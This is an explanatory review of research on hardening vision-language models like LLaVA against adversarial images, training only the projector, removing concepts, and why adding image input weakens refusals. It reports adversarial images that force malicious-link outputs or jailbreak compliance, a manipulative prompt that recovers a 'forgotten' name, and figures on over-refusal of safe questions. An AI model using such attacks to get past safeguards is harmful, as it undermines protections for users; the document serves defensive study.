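Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, trains a new encoder f to imitate the original encoder f₀ even when someone has altered the image. For each training image x, it minimises

L(f, x) = max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖², over all images z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The image z is an altered version of x, and ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. The term ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖² is the squared distance between the new encoder's features for the altered image and the original encoder's features for the clean one. The maximum is this distance for the worst alteration within the limit. Training alternates between searching for that alteration in ten small steps and updating f to reduce the distance, while f₀ stays frozen.

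The clean image x is itself one of the allowed versions of z, so the loss also limits how far the features of clean images can drift:

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ L(f, x)

If the loss is small, the projector receives almost the same input as before, whether or not the image has been altered. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model. FARE needs no labels or captions. Two passes through ImageNet were enough to train the encoder, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

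In practice the loss cannot reach zero. Suppose two photos x and x′ show the same sign with and without some faint lettering, and differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. The image halfway between them is an allowed alteration of both, so f has to give it features close to f₀(x) and also close to f₀(x′). It follows that

‖f₀(x) − f₀(x′)‖ ≤ √L(f, x) + √L(f, x′)

If the original encoder distinguishes the two photos clearly, the new one must do badly on at least one of them. The objective therefore makes some loss of faint detail unavoidable, and a larger ε makes it worse.

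The table shows Schlarmann and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each pair of numbers gives the score on clean images, then the score under attack at 4/255. The POPE scores are for clean images only.

| Encoder | Captions (COCO) | General questions (VQAv2) | Questions about text (TextVQA) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 84.5 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 80.8 |
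| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 76.3 |

FARE did better against attacks that try to make the model output a particular sentence, such as one with a link to a malicious website. All 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded with the original CLIP, and none succeeded with FARE trained at the same strength. Forcing an exact sentence is harder than spoiling an answer, so the model can resist all of these attacks and still lose more than half its caption score in the table.

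An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match altered ImageNet photos to their class labels. It gave LLaVA lower caption scores both on clean images (88.3) and under attack (35.3). One likely reason is that TeCoA's loss depends only on the direction of the feature vector, but LLaVA's projector is also sensitive to its length.

Later replacements for CLIP have improved on FARE only slightly. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that keeps an altered image's features closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's average caption score rose from 30.6 with FARE to 32.7, and its accuracy on questions from 23.6% to 24.5%. Both scores fell slightly on clean images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports larger gains from hardening CLIP on web images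 with their accompanying text, but it tested CLIP as a classifier rather than as part of a multimodal model.

### Does hardening make a model hallucinate?

FARE lowered the POPE F1 score by about eight points, far more than most of the CLIP repairs for grounding raised it. Malik, Naseer and Khan's results suggest that this is mostly because the model overlooks objects that are present, which can also lower F1. Schlarmann and colleagues describe the drop as hallucination.

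They report both accuracy and F1 for their own versions of these models. Let r be the share of present objects that a model confirms and q the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. Half the questions are about present objects, so

accuracy = (1 + r − q) ÷ 2 and F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + q)

Accuracy and F1 give two equations, which can be solved for r and q. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA with the original CLIP had an accuracy of 85.8% and an F1 of 84.9, so r ≈ 80% and q ≈ 8%. With FARE, accuracy was 78.6% and F1 was 75.4, so r ≈ 66% and q ≈ 9%. The hardened model missed many more of the objects present but reported hardly any more that were absent. This is still a serious loss of grounding, but it comes from poorer vision, so training the language model to be more cautious would not help. POPE results are weak evidence about long captions, where the effect could be different.

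### Training the model around a hardened encoder

FARE's features must stay close to CLIP's, which limits how much the encoder can be hardened. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement. They took two large encoders that other researchers had hardened on web-scale data and then again on ImageNet, and trained LLaVA with them so that the language model could adapt to the new features.

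Under a strong attack at 4/255, the larger version scored 76.6 on COCO captions, against 35.1 for FARE. On clean images, it scored lower than FARE on captions (110.4 against 117.3) and much lower on questions about text (24.3% against 33.4%). LLaVA with the original CLIP scored 126.5 and 44.1% on these clean tests. Much greater resistance is therefore possible, but the cause is unclear because the new encoders differed from FARE's in both size and training.

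Malik, Naseer and Khan's 2026 study is more informative because it tests a wider range of encoders with the same LLaVA-1.5-7B training, which is LLaVA's usual two-stage recipe with LoRA for the language model. The attacked scores below come from the study's strongest attack, at 8/255, which tries several correct answers as targets and then attacks the images again where those attempts failed. Caption scores are averaged over two datasets and question scores over four.

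| Encoder | Data used for hardening | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with labels | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| FARE | ImageNet without labels | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-G | Web images with text, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
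| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Of the hardening methods, adversarial pretraining on web images paired with text carried over best to the whole model. AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained this way, has the same architecture and size as the original CLIP and FARE, so its advantage does not come from a bigger network. On clean images it lost only about four points on captions and three on questions. Under a simpler attack at 4/255 it still scored 81.5 on captions and 43.0% on questions. The strongest attack at 8/255 cut its caption score by more than half and its question accuracy by half, so even the best encoder of this size offers only partial protection.

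Further hardening on ImageNet made captioning and answering questions about text worse. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are the same size, but only AdvXL-H went through the ImageNet stage. Its COCO caption score was 106.3 on clean images and 43.9 under the strongest attack, compared with 122.7 and 57.2 for AdvXLCLIP-H. Its accuracy on questions about text was 21.0%, compared with 42.3%. An encoder can sort photos into ImageNet's classes without reading any writing in them, so this loss is not surprising.

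Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that text, rather than scale alone, is the critical factor. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the only encoder hardened purely on labelled images, ViT-B/16, is small and was trained only on ImageNet. The comparison would need an encoder hardened on billions of images without text to separate the effect of text from that of scale.

A developer can screen encoders with little compute before training a whole model. The developer fits a single matrix W that maps the hardened encoder's features onto CLIP's, then tests whether the mapped features still match the right class names under a weak attack. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G passed this test easily, while the encoders hardened only on ImageNet did much worse, which matches how the encoders later performed in LLaVA.

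### Adversarial training of the later parts

Developers can also train the projector and language model on altered images. During visual instruction tuning, each training image x gets an alteration δ that makes the correct answer a as unlikely as possible, and the model then learns to give that answer anyway:

minimise over θ: max −log p_θ(a | x + δ, question), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

θ stands for the weights being trained. Malik, Naseer and Khan used three attack steps per image at 4/255 and kept the encoder frozen.

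With the original CLIP, this failed. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, while the scores under the strongest attack stayed near zero. This is probably because the features of an altered image no longer contained the evidence for the right answer, so the language model could reduce its loss only by relying less on the image, which would also hurt it on clean photos.

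With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised caption scores under the strongest attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, caption scores fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. The trade-off looks reasonable for questions but poor for captions, where the model lost about twice as much on clean images as it gained under attack. The POPE score rose slightly, from 83.4 to 84.8, but stayed below the original CLIP's 86.4.

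Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under the strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1, which is worse than with no adversarial instruction tuning. Clean performance improved slightly, and the weaker attack at 4/255 did little extra damage, so a developer who tested only on clean images or with the weaker attack could miss the problem. The instruction data is tiny compared with the data that hardened the encoder, and training on it seems to undo some of what the encoder had learned.

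An earlier study appears to disagree. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) hardened a large CLIP encoder from scratch on web images and captions, then ran adversarial instruction tuning with the encoder unfrozen. Accuracy on general questions under attack at 8/255 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%. But they updated the encoder at a twentieth of the usual learning rate, which probably limited any erosion. They also did not compare this with a frozen encoder, so the gain may have come entirely from the projector and the language model. Like Malik, Naseer and Khan, they found that this tuning ruined a model with the original CLIP.

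The two studies together support hardening the encoder first and then leaving it frozen, or nearly so. Wang, Xie and colleagues' method is a much bigger undertaking than FARE, since the encoder alone took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They report almost no loss of performance on clean images before the adversarial instruction tuning, with a COCO caption score of 120.1 against 121.7 for the original CLIP. But their encoder was also larger than the one it replaced, and the extra size may hide some of the loss from hardening.

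A developer without the resources to do this might instead add random noise to each image before the encoder processes it. In Malik, Naseer and Khan's tests, this raised ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of models with hardened encoders, even when the attacker planned for that kind of noise. Performance on clean images fell only slightly. The defence does not hold against an attacker who knows all of it and can adapt to it.

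### Fog, low contrast and second encoders

A model that resists deliberate alterations to images may still do poorly on images degraded by bad weather or a poor camera. Malik, Naseer and Khan applied 15 ordinary distortions to COCO images at five strengths and measured how much the caption score fell from the mildest to the strongest.

| Distortion | Original CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
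| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

The hardened encoders performed well on JPEG compression but very poorly on fog and low contrast. Fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and hardening trains an encoder to ignore small differences. The original CLIP might well be the safer choice for a model that has to describe the road ahead in fog.

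Combining a hardened encoder with the original CLIP restores clean performance but removes most of the protection. When Malik, Naseer and Khan fed features from AdvXL-G and CLIP into the same model, its average clean score on two caption sets and TextVQA rose from 66.6 to 85.5, as high as with CLIP alone, but its score under attack at 4/255 fell from 53.6 to 12.7. An attacker needs only one vulnerable route to the language model, so adding a second encoder to improve grounding can undo the protection of the first.

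### Harmful images that need no alteration

Attackers also use altered images to make a model comply with harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on 40 such requests, with images altered to different degrees, and counted how many succeeded.

| Limit on the alteration | Original CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

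At 16/255, the alteration doubled the number of successes with the original CLIP but added only two with FARE. With an unaltered image (first row), about a third of the requests succeeded whichever encoder the model had. Hardening therefore removed most of the alteration's effect but did not reduce how often the model complied when the image was unaltered. The numbers are small, and Schlarmann and colleagues warn that better attacks might do more damage.

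Malik, Naseer and Khan ran a larger test with about 1,200 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. At 16/255, LLaVA gave 573 toxic answers with the original CLIP, 274 with FARE and 217 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Adding adversarial instruction tuning to AdvXLCLIP-L lowered its count to 196. At 128/255, where the alteration is plainly visible, FARE gave more toxic answers than the original CLIP (626 against 541), while AdvXLCLIP-L gave 271. Without a count for unaltered images, we can't tell how many of the remaining toxic answers the attack caused.

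The first row of the table barely changes because FARE trains the new encoder to give every clean image the same features as the original encoder did. A photo of household chemicals and a picture of a harmful instruction in large black letters are both clean images, so if hardening works as intended, the language model receives their content as clearly as before. A badly hardened encoder might reduce compliance with written instructions because it reads text poorly, but it would then also misread medicine labels and street signs.

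Strong hardening may even push attackers towards visible writing. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their own hardened model at 16/255, the altered images began to show partly legible pieces of the sentence the attack was meant to make the model produce. Faint noise no longer worked well, so the search for an effective alteration produced something closer to text. Reading text is one of the encoder's functions, and hardening against small alterations isn't meant to prevent it.

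Hardening the vision encoder also does not protect against the user's typed question, which never passes through it. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found that hardening CLIP's image encoder leaves its text encoder as vulnerable as before. With one character changed in each text, CLIP classified only 44.5% of news items correctly, which rose to 63.3% once they had hardened the text encoder too. LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder, so any protection against manipulated or openly harmful wording has to come from the language model. Refusing a request about an image that the encoder has read correctly also depends on the language model, and safety training on harmful images targets this behaviour.

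## How much behaviour can be changed through the projector alone?

Training only the projector leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the model answers text-only questions exactly as before. Hardening the vision encoder also preserves these answers, but the projector is much smaller and easier to train.

Training the projector can teach a frozen language model a lot about images. It can also change the model's general behaviour when an image is present, including whether it reasons before answering. There is much less evidence that it could reliably correct safety behaviour. The two largest projector-only experiments below did not test refusals, and one of them suggests that a user could override what the projector had learned.

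### What stays fixed and what can change

The projector's weights affect an answer only through the projected image features, so training the projector cannot change the answer to a question without an image. When there is an image, training the projector changes the language model's input, which can completely change the answer even though the language model itself stays the same.

*Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) compares training only the projector to prompt engineering. Both search for an input that gets the desired answer from a fixed model. Projector training is less constrained, because the projector's vectors need not correspond to real words and can differ for every image.

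The usual projector also has two limits that matter for safety. It converts each image patch separately, so it cannot compare patches or count objects by itself, and it never receives the user's question. For a photo of household chemicals, its output is the same whether the user asks how to store them safely or how to make a poisonous gas. The frozen language model has to tell these requests apart. A projector that made refusal more likely for such photos would probably make the model refuse some harmless questions too.

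### Teaching language models to recognise 3D objects

Iskandar and colleagues tested whether a language model needs any training of its own to handle a new kind of input. Their inputs were 3D objects, each represented by 8,192 coloured points. A frozen encoder turned the points into 513 feature vectors, and a projector of 8 to 11 million weights passed these to one of three language models. They trained only the projector in half the runs, and in the other half they also trained LoRA adapters on the language model, which added 32 to 43 million trainable weights.

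Every run had 16 hours on one GPU, and projector-only training got through roughly twice as many examples in that time. The table gives the percentage of objects each model named correctly, averaged over two wordings of the question. The projector-only score comes first in each pair.

| Language model | ModelNet40 | Objaverse | OmniObject3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 / 53.5 | 64.0 / 63.2 | 44.9 / 39.8 |
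| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.6 / 58.9 | 60.9 / 69.9 | 40.7 / 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0 / 55.7 | 70.9 / 70.7 | 43.5 / 48.1 |

Projector-only training scored higher than joint training in six of the nine comparisons, though by less than a point in three of them. Joint training scored higher in the other three, by four to nine points. Iskandar and colleagues conclude that adapting the language model is unnecessary, but that is too strong for the two Qwen models. The scores are also noisy. Llama's projector-only score on Objaverse fell from 70.1% after 12 hours to 64.0% after 16, and each configuration had only one run. Projector-only training still appears competitive for the same computing time.

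Captions gave a similar result. AI judges compared each caption with eight views of the object and counted correct and incorrect details. According to one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, joint training, which also updates the language model, gave all three models' captions slightly more correct details and slightly more incorrect ones. The share of correct details barely changed, at about 72% for Llama and 77% for the two Qwen models.

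The clearest difference between joint and projector-only training was in their effect on the language models' existing abilities. The next table gives scores before and after joint training. Projector-only training leaves the scores at their "before" values because it doesn't change the language models' weights.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.5 → 10.4 | 80.4 → 38.8 | 83.6 → 67.8 |
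| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.0 → 0.6 | 90.9 → 82.0 | 92.3 → 92.3 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 64.0 → 0.0 | 82.9 → 72.0 | 84.8 → 80.5 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 37.3 → 11.2 | 45.0 → 45.5 | 51.4 → 51.3 |

Llama could no longer write coherent answers to open-ended questions. Its adapters had ten times the learning rate of the Qwen adapters, which probably explains much of the collapse, so the Qwen results are a better guide to ordinary joint training. The two Qwen models kept their knowledge but became worse at following instructions, sometimes replying with a caption-like description when asked for a number. Some of their scores on multiple-choice questions about images rose, but that test only compares the probabilities of the listed options, so it cannot detect this failure.

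A developer might avoid the damage to text answers by switching the adapters on only when the user supplies a 3D object. Iskandar and colleagues did not test this, but they did remove the adapters while keeping the jointly trained projector. Recognition generally got worse, because the two parts come to depend on each other when they are trained together. On Objaverse, with the question "What is this?", the larger Qwen model dropped from 75.2% to 49.1%, while the version whose projector was trained alone scored 74.1%.

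### A small projector for a very large language model

The 3D experiment used language models of up to 9 billion weights. Lee and colleagues applied the same approach to GLM-5.2, a text-only model about 80 times larger, with a frozen vision encoder from another model, Kimi K2.6. They trained a 50-million-weight projector first on 131,072 conversations about images and then, by reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems shown as pictures.

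With images, the combined model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures. Without the images it still scored 42.3%, far above the 12.2% expected from guessing, because it could often answer using its knowledge and the wording of the questions. The projector therefore contributed about 14.5 points, much less than the 56.8% alone would suggest.

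The benefit was uneven across BLINK, a set of 14 tests of visual perception. Images raised the score by 24 points on questions about spatial relations and by 20 on judging which of two points is closer, but lowered it by 14 on comparing how light or dark two surfaces were. On the eight tests that require several images, the overall gain was only 1.8 points, and nearly half the answers contained no usable choice. The training data had only single images, and the model did not learn to compare images from it.

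How much a projector can achieve depends partly on the size of the language model. Lee and colleagues trained projectors in the same way for four Qwen3 models. The MMMU-Pro score rose from 31.9% with 4 billion weights to 45.3% with 14 billion, then levelled off at 43.4% with 32 billion. Scores without images stayed about the same, so the larger models could evidently do more with the same visual features.

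To test manipulated inputs, Lee and colleagues distorted the MMMU-Pro images given to GLM-5.3, a newer model with a projector trained in the same way. Moderate noise, brightening and loss of colour did not clearly lower its score of 62.9%. Extreme noise lowered it by 21 points, and brightening by a factor of twelve lowered it by 17. They did not try adversarial images. The encoder had not been hardened, so this result is no evidence that the projector would protect against them.

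### Adding one skill at a time

The experiment closest to a correction further trained GLM-5.2's projector on a single visual skill. Each skill had only 1,000 training examples, repeated ten times. The table shows accuracy on the matching BLINK test, and on the other 13 tests combined, before and after this training.

| Skill trained | Matching test | Other 13 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same point in two images | 26.2 → 56.4 | 41.8 → 45.5 |
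| Judging which images are alike | 57.8 → 84.4 | 39.1 → 45.0 |
| Comparing art styles | 53.8 → 76.9 | 39.5 → 42.1 |
| Locating objects | 47.5 → 63.1 | 39.3 → 43.4 |
| Fitting in a missing piece | 50.7 → 56.7 | 39.5 → 39.3 |
| Counting | 40.0 → 45.8 | 40.4 → 43.3 |

Lee and colleagues tried nine skills, and each improved by 6 to 30 points on its matching test. The largest loss on the other tests was 0.2 points. These gains are large for so little data, and they show that the encoder's features already contained information that the earlier projector had not made usable.

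The lack of side effects is less impressive than it looks. Guessing scores about 42% on BLINK's single-image tests and 37% on the others, so a model that starts at 39% to 42% overall has almost no room to fall. Most of the combined scores rose after training, even though the tests cover quite different skills, possibly because the model learned to handle the layout, in which several pictures appear side by side as one image. Repeating MMMU-Pro after each round of training would be a fairer test of side effects, but Lee and colleagues report only BLINK here.

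The language model also limited which skills the projector could add. With Qwen3-32B in place of GLM-5.2, the same training raised the score for finding the same point from 26% to 54%, nearly as much as before. But the scores for counting and for matching object parts that serve the same function fell slightly. With one run per skill and an average of about 136 questions per test, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

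These results suggest that projector training could help reduce object hallucination when the features contain the right evidence but the language model does not use it. However, the contrastive projector training that Jing and colleagues tried had mixed effects on questions about which objects are present.

### How a projector stopped frozen models from reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer. In the first stage of Lee and colleagues' training, every example had an empty reasoning block followed directly by the answer. This stage was meant to teach the projector about images, but the loss also fell when the projector made the empty block more likely. Because the language model was frozen, the projector could do this only by changing the vectors that represent the image. Those vectors came to carry something like an instruction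 to answer at once, along with the image's content.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on the four Qwen3 models by switching reasoning on in the prompt and counting how many answers to MMMU-Pro questions contained reasoning. The table also shows accuracy before and after the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Language model | Answers with reasoning, before | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
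|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 44.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 44.4% | 43.4% |

The reinforcement learning also trained only the projector. The model saw an image of a mathematics problem, wrote eight attempts at it, and received a reward for each:

R = 0.25 × (correct format) + 0.25 × (some reasoning) + 0.5 × (correct answer)

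An attempt with no reasoning or no final answer received no reward. Training then adjusted the projector to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. This restored reasoning at all four model sizes. The two smaller models gained five to six points in accuracy, while the two larger ones had less to recover and changed by about a point.

Frozen weights therefore do not guarantee unchanged behaviour when an image is present. The language model could still reason, and would have done so as before on a text question, but the projected image made it much less likely to. Refusals could be vulnerable in the same way. Training a projector on thousands of examples in which the model always answers helpfully might make the image vectors encourage compliance, though Lee and colleagues did not test for this. It would be sensible to repeat safety tests with images, including harmless ones, after any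 projector training.

Lee and colleagues warn that deliberately training the projector to encourage refusals would give only a weak guarantee, because behaviour passed through the projector acts like an instruction in the prompt and a stronger prompt can override it. They present this as a limitation, not an experimental result, but their figures lend it some support. Before the reinforcement learning, the two larger models reasoned in most of their MMMU-Pro answers when the prompt asked for it, even with a projector trained to suppress reasoning. A user trying to get around a refusal would also control the text of the prompt.

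### Why a rough match is often enough

These results seem hard to reconcile with evidence that projector training normally teaches very little. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) examined the first stage of LLaVA's training recipe, in which only the projector is trained.

Most of the first stage's benefit came from a small part of the data. With a language model of 1.4 billion weights, the average score on 16 benchmarks was 30.9 without the first stage and 38.2 with all 558,000 captioned images. The score was 37.1 with a tenth of the images and 37.7 with a fifth.

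They then trained two projectors on different collections of captions, from the same random starting weights, and mixed them:

W = (1 − α)·W₁ + α·W₂

Every tested mixture of the two projectors had a better average score than either projector alone. This suggests that the first stage doesn't have to find one precise translation from image features to words. If it did, blending two different solutions should have made the score worse. The result depends on the two projectors sharing a starting point. Equally mixing two projectors with different random starting weights reduced the caption score from about 80 to 0.7.

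Gröger and colleagues concluded that the first stage makes a coarse match, which moves image features into the general region of the language model's inputs. To test this, they built a projector without any training. Their method, PORTAL, computes the average of the image features, μₛ, and the average of the language model's word vectors, μₜ. For each set it also finds the 512 directions along which the vectors vary most, V, and the amount of variation along each, σ. The projector's first layer is then

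x = W·v + b, with W = Vₜ · diag(σₜ/σₛ) · Vₛᵀ and b = μₜ − W·μₛ

The method measures each image feature along the main directions of the image data, rescales the result, and places it along the main directions of the word vectors. It pairs directions only by rank, so the direction along which images vary most is matched with the direction along which word vectors vary most. Nothing in the calculation connects a picture of a dog with the word "dog". The method needs about 1,000 images without captions and takes less than 30 seconds.

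After the usual second stage, models that started from PORTAL reached between 96% and 106% of the average score of models with a trained first-stage projector, across seven combinations of encoder and language model. Their F1 scores on POPE were 0.2 to 2.2 points higher, which is too small a gain to count as a repair. With the CLIP encoder, even starting from a random projector gave a POPE score within about half a point of the trained one, so the benchmark is hardly sensitive to the difference. With the SigLIP encoder, however, starting from a random projector lowered the F1 score from 84.6 to 79.1.

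All these scores come from models whose second training stage also updated the language model. The language model could adapt to the projector's vectors, so a rough initial match was enough. If the language model is frozen, the projector has to do all the adapting.

Lee and colleagues also began with a calculated match, a linear map from the word vectors of the encoder's original language model to those of the new one. For the Qwen3 models, this map left 77% to 89% of the variation unexplained. The training loss then plateaued before falling sharply, from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps for the 14-billion-weight model. Models on the plateau were already using the image, since removing it raised the loss from about 0.9 to 4.0. The later drop seems to reflect a finer fit that a frozen language model needs.

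Even the finished projector did not literally translate images into words. In GLM-5.2, the projected vectors were about as close to their nearest word vectors as random vectors were, with average cosine similarities of 0.059 and 0.057 respectively. Yet a simple classifier could use the projected vectors alone to separate an object from its background almost perfectly. This is further evidence that the low similarity Jing and colleagues found in LLaVA is not a fault in itself.

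If a developer trains the language model after correcting the projector, the language model may compensate for the change. Isolating the projector's contribution therefore requires keeping the language model frozen until training ends.

### Removing a concept from a model's answers

Sometimes a developer wants a model to stop recognising something, such as a private person's face. *SPACE* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) studies the case where the developer no longer has any images of the person or object. Its method trains the model on images of related things. For example, to make LLaVA-1.5-7B stop naming one fruit, it uses pictures of similar fruits with their correct names and a penalty that pushes the image features away from the target's name. It also restricts the updates to disturb recognition of other fruits as little as possible.

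The standard version trains the projector and the language model's LoRA adapters, and keeps the encoder frozen. Zhang and colleagues also ran it with the projector frozen, one of the few direct tests of what training the projector adds. They repeated the procedure for 20 fruits. Forget accuracy is the share of target images that the model still names correctly, so lower is better. Retain accuracy is the share of images of related fruits that it names correctly.

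| Version | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 67.9% | 58.2% |
| Adapters and projector trained | 5.4% | 62.1% | 58.0% |
| Adapters trained, projector frozen | 9.3% | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Training the projector as well as the adapters removed about four more points of unwanted recognition but lowered the score on related fruits by 1.5 points. With the projector frozen, the adapters achieved 94% of the total reduction. Part of the extra drop on related fruits may come from the method's design, which restricts some adapter updates to protect related concepts but leaves projector updates unrestricted. No version trained only the projector, so the experiment didn't measure how much unwanted recognition that would remove.

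The standard version held up fairly well when the wording of the question changed. In a separate test with 20 celebrities, the model named the target in 96.7% of answers to three direct questions before training and 7.2% afterwards. A more manipulative prompt, which said someone had called the person unidentifiable and asked for the name to correct them, still elicited the name 12.3% of the time. The model also retained most of its text-based knowledge of the celebrities, and its accuracy on factual questions fell only from 88.3% to 86.7%.

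Much of the visual information remained in the model after the fruit experiment. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the trained model's features, it identified the targets with 71% accuracy, down from more than 95%. The correction mainly broke the link between the image and the name. That is enough to stop ordinary users, but someone with access to the weights could still recover much of what the model was supposed to forget.

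### Safety modules beside the projector

Another option is to leave the projector's role unchanged and add a separate module that checks the image for harmful content. Unlike a filter, which only blocks inputs or outputs, this module can change the language model's answers by passing it additional vectors.

*Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced SafeVLM, an early example built on LLaVA-1.5. SafeVLM adds a second projector for safety-related features, a set of safety tokens, and a small classifier, and trains them in two stages. The tokens are trainable vectors added to the model's input, so the language model receives a signal about risk as well as a description of the image.

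*HoliSafe* (2026) describes a more recent version, a visual guard module that developers can attach to existing models. The module learns to classify the harm in an image, while safety training teaches the combined model to give safer answers. The classification can then serve as a reason for a refusal. Because the training also changes how the model responds, better safety scores cannot be credited to the module alone.

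Such a module can clearly flag a violent or hateful picture, which an ordinary projector is not specifically trained to do. It helps less with the photo of household chemicals, where the harm comes from the question. *HoliSafe*'s training data includes pairs in which the image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. To refuse those, the model still has to combine the two in the language model.

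## Why does adding image input weaken a language model's refusals?

A language model has usually learned to refuse harmful written requests before developers connect it to a vision encoder. Afterwards it refuses fewer of them, for two reasons. Visual instruction tuning changes the language model's weights, which can weaken refusals even when the user sends no image. An image also shifts the model's activations away from the region where it learned to refuse, even with no further change to the weights.

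Changed weights and shifted activations need different corrections. Making the model treat images more like text corrects the activations, but at best the model will then refuse requests with images as reliably as it still refuses text-only ones. Repairing the weights to restore refusals on text does little for requests that come with an image.

### Telling the two causes apart

Suppose a developer gives the same harmful requests to the original language model and to the multimodal model built from it. Let U₀ be the share of requests that the original model answers and U the share that the multimodal model answers. The total loss of refusals then splits into three parts:

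U(image) − U₀(text) = [U(text) − U₀(text)] + [U(blank) − U(text)] + [U(image) − U(blank)]

The first bracket compares two sets of weights on identical text, so it measures the damage from visual training. The second keeps the weights the same and adds only a blank image, so it measures the effect of having any image at all. The third measures what the content of the real image adds.

### Weaker refusals on text alone

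Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the text model it came from, without giving either model an image. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of XSTest's 200 unsafe requests, while LLaVA, after full fine-tuning, failed to refuse 26.5%.

One possible culprit was the training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as harmful, including sexual material and prompts designed to get around refusals. Retraining without them lowered the failure rate only to 22.5%, which undid 8 of the 34 additional failures. The 13-billion-weight model recovered better, going from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to its Vicuna's 5.5%. (With the original data, LoRA versions of both models were less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones.)

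LLaVA also accepted more of XSTest's safe questions than Vicuna did, 91% compared with 74%. In both 7-billion-weight models, the share of safe questions accepted was about 65 points higher than the share of unsafe ones. On this test, visual training seems to have made the model more likely to answer any question, without making it much worse at telling safe questions from unsafe ones.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered harmful examples out of the training data, using a newer version of Llama Guard for the text and a detector for sexual content for the images. They then applied LLaVA's recipe to Llama-2 Chat 7B, a safety-trained text model. The share of harmful text requests it answered still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On other benchmarks that included images, the share was 96.2%.

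The adapted model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and languages stayed at 51.4, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem. Some of the lost caution had been excessive, since the original model refused 68% of XSTest's safe questions and the adapted one refused 20%. But the adapted model also answered more than half of harmful requests, which is clearly a safety failure.

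Not every study finds this damage. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared three multimodal models with the language models they were built on, using written descriptions of weapons, pornography and other sensitive scenes. Refusal rates fell by less than three percentage points in every category.

The type of request may explain much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used plain descriptions. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' experiment, the share of requests answered rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, a benchmark with many disguised requests, and from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench. Zong and colleagues also found only a small change for plain harmful instructions, from 3.3% to 6.5%. After visual training, a model may still refuse obvious cases but answer too many of the harder ones, although the studies also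 used different models.

### Which layers of the language model to protect

To find where the damage occurs, Lee, Kim and colleagues ran harmful questions through Llama-2 Chat before and after visual training and compared the activations at each layer. The activations were nearly identical in the earliest layers, but their cosine similarity fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and to about 0.2 in deeper ones. Other researchers had previously identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising and refusing malicious requests.

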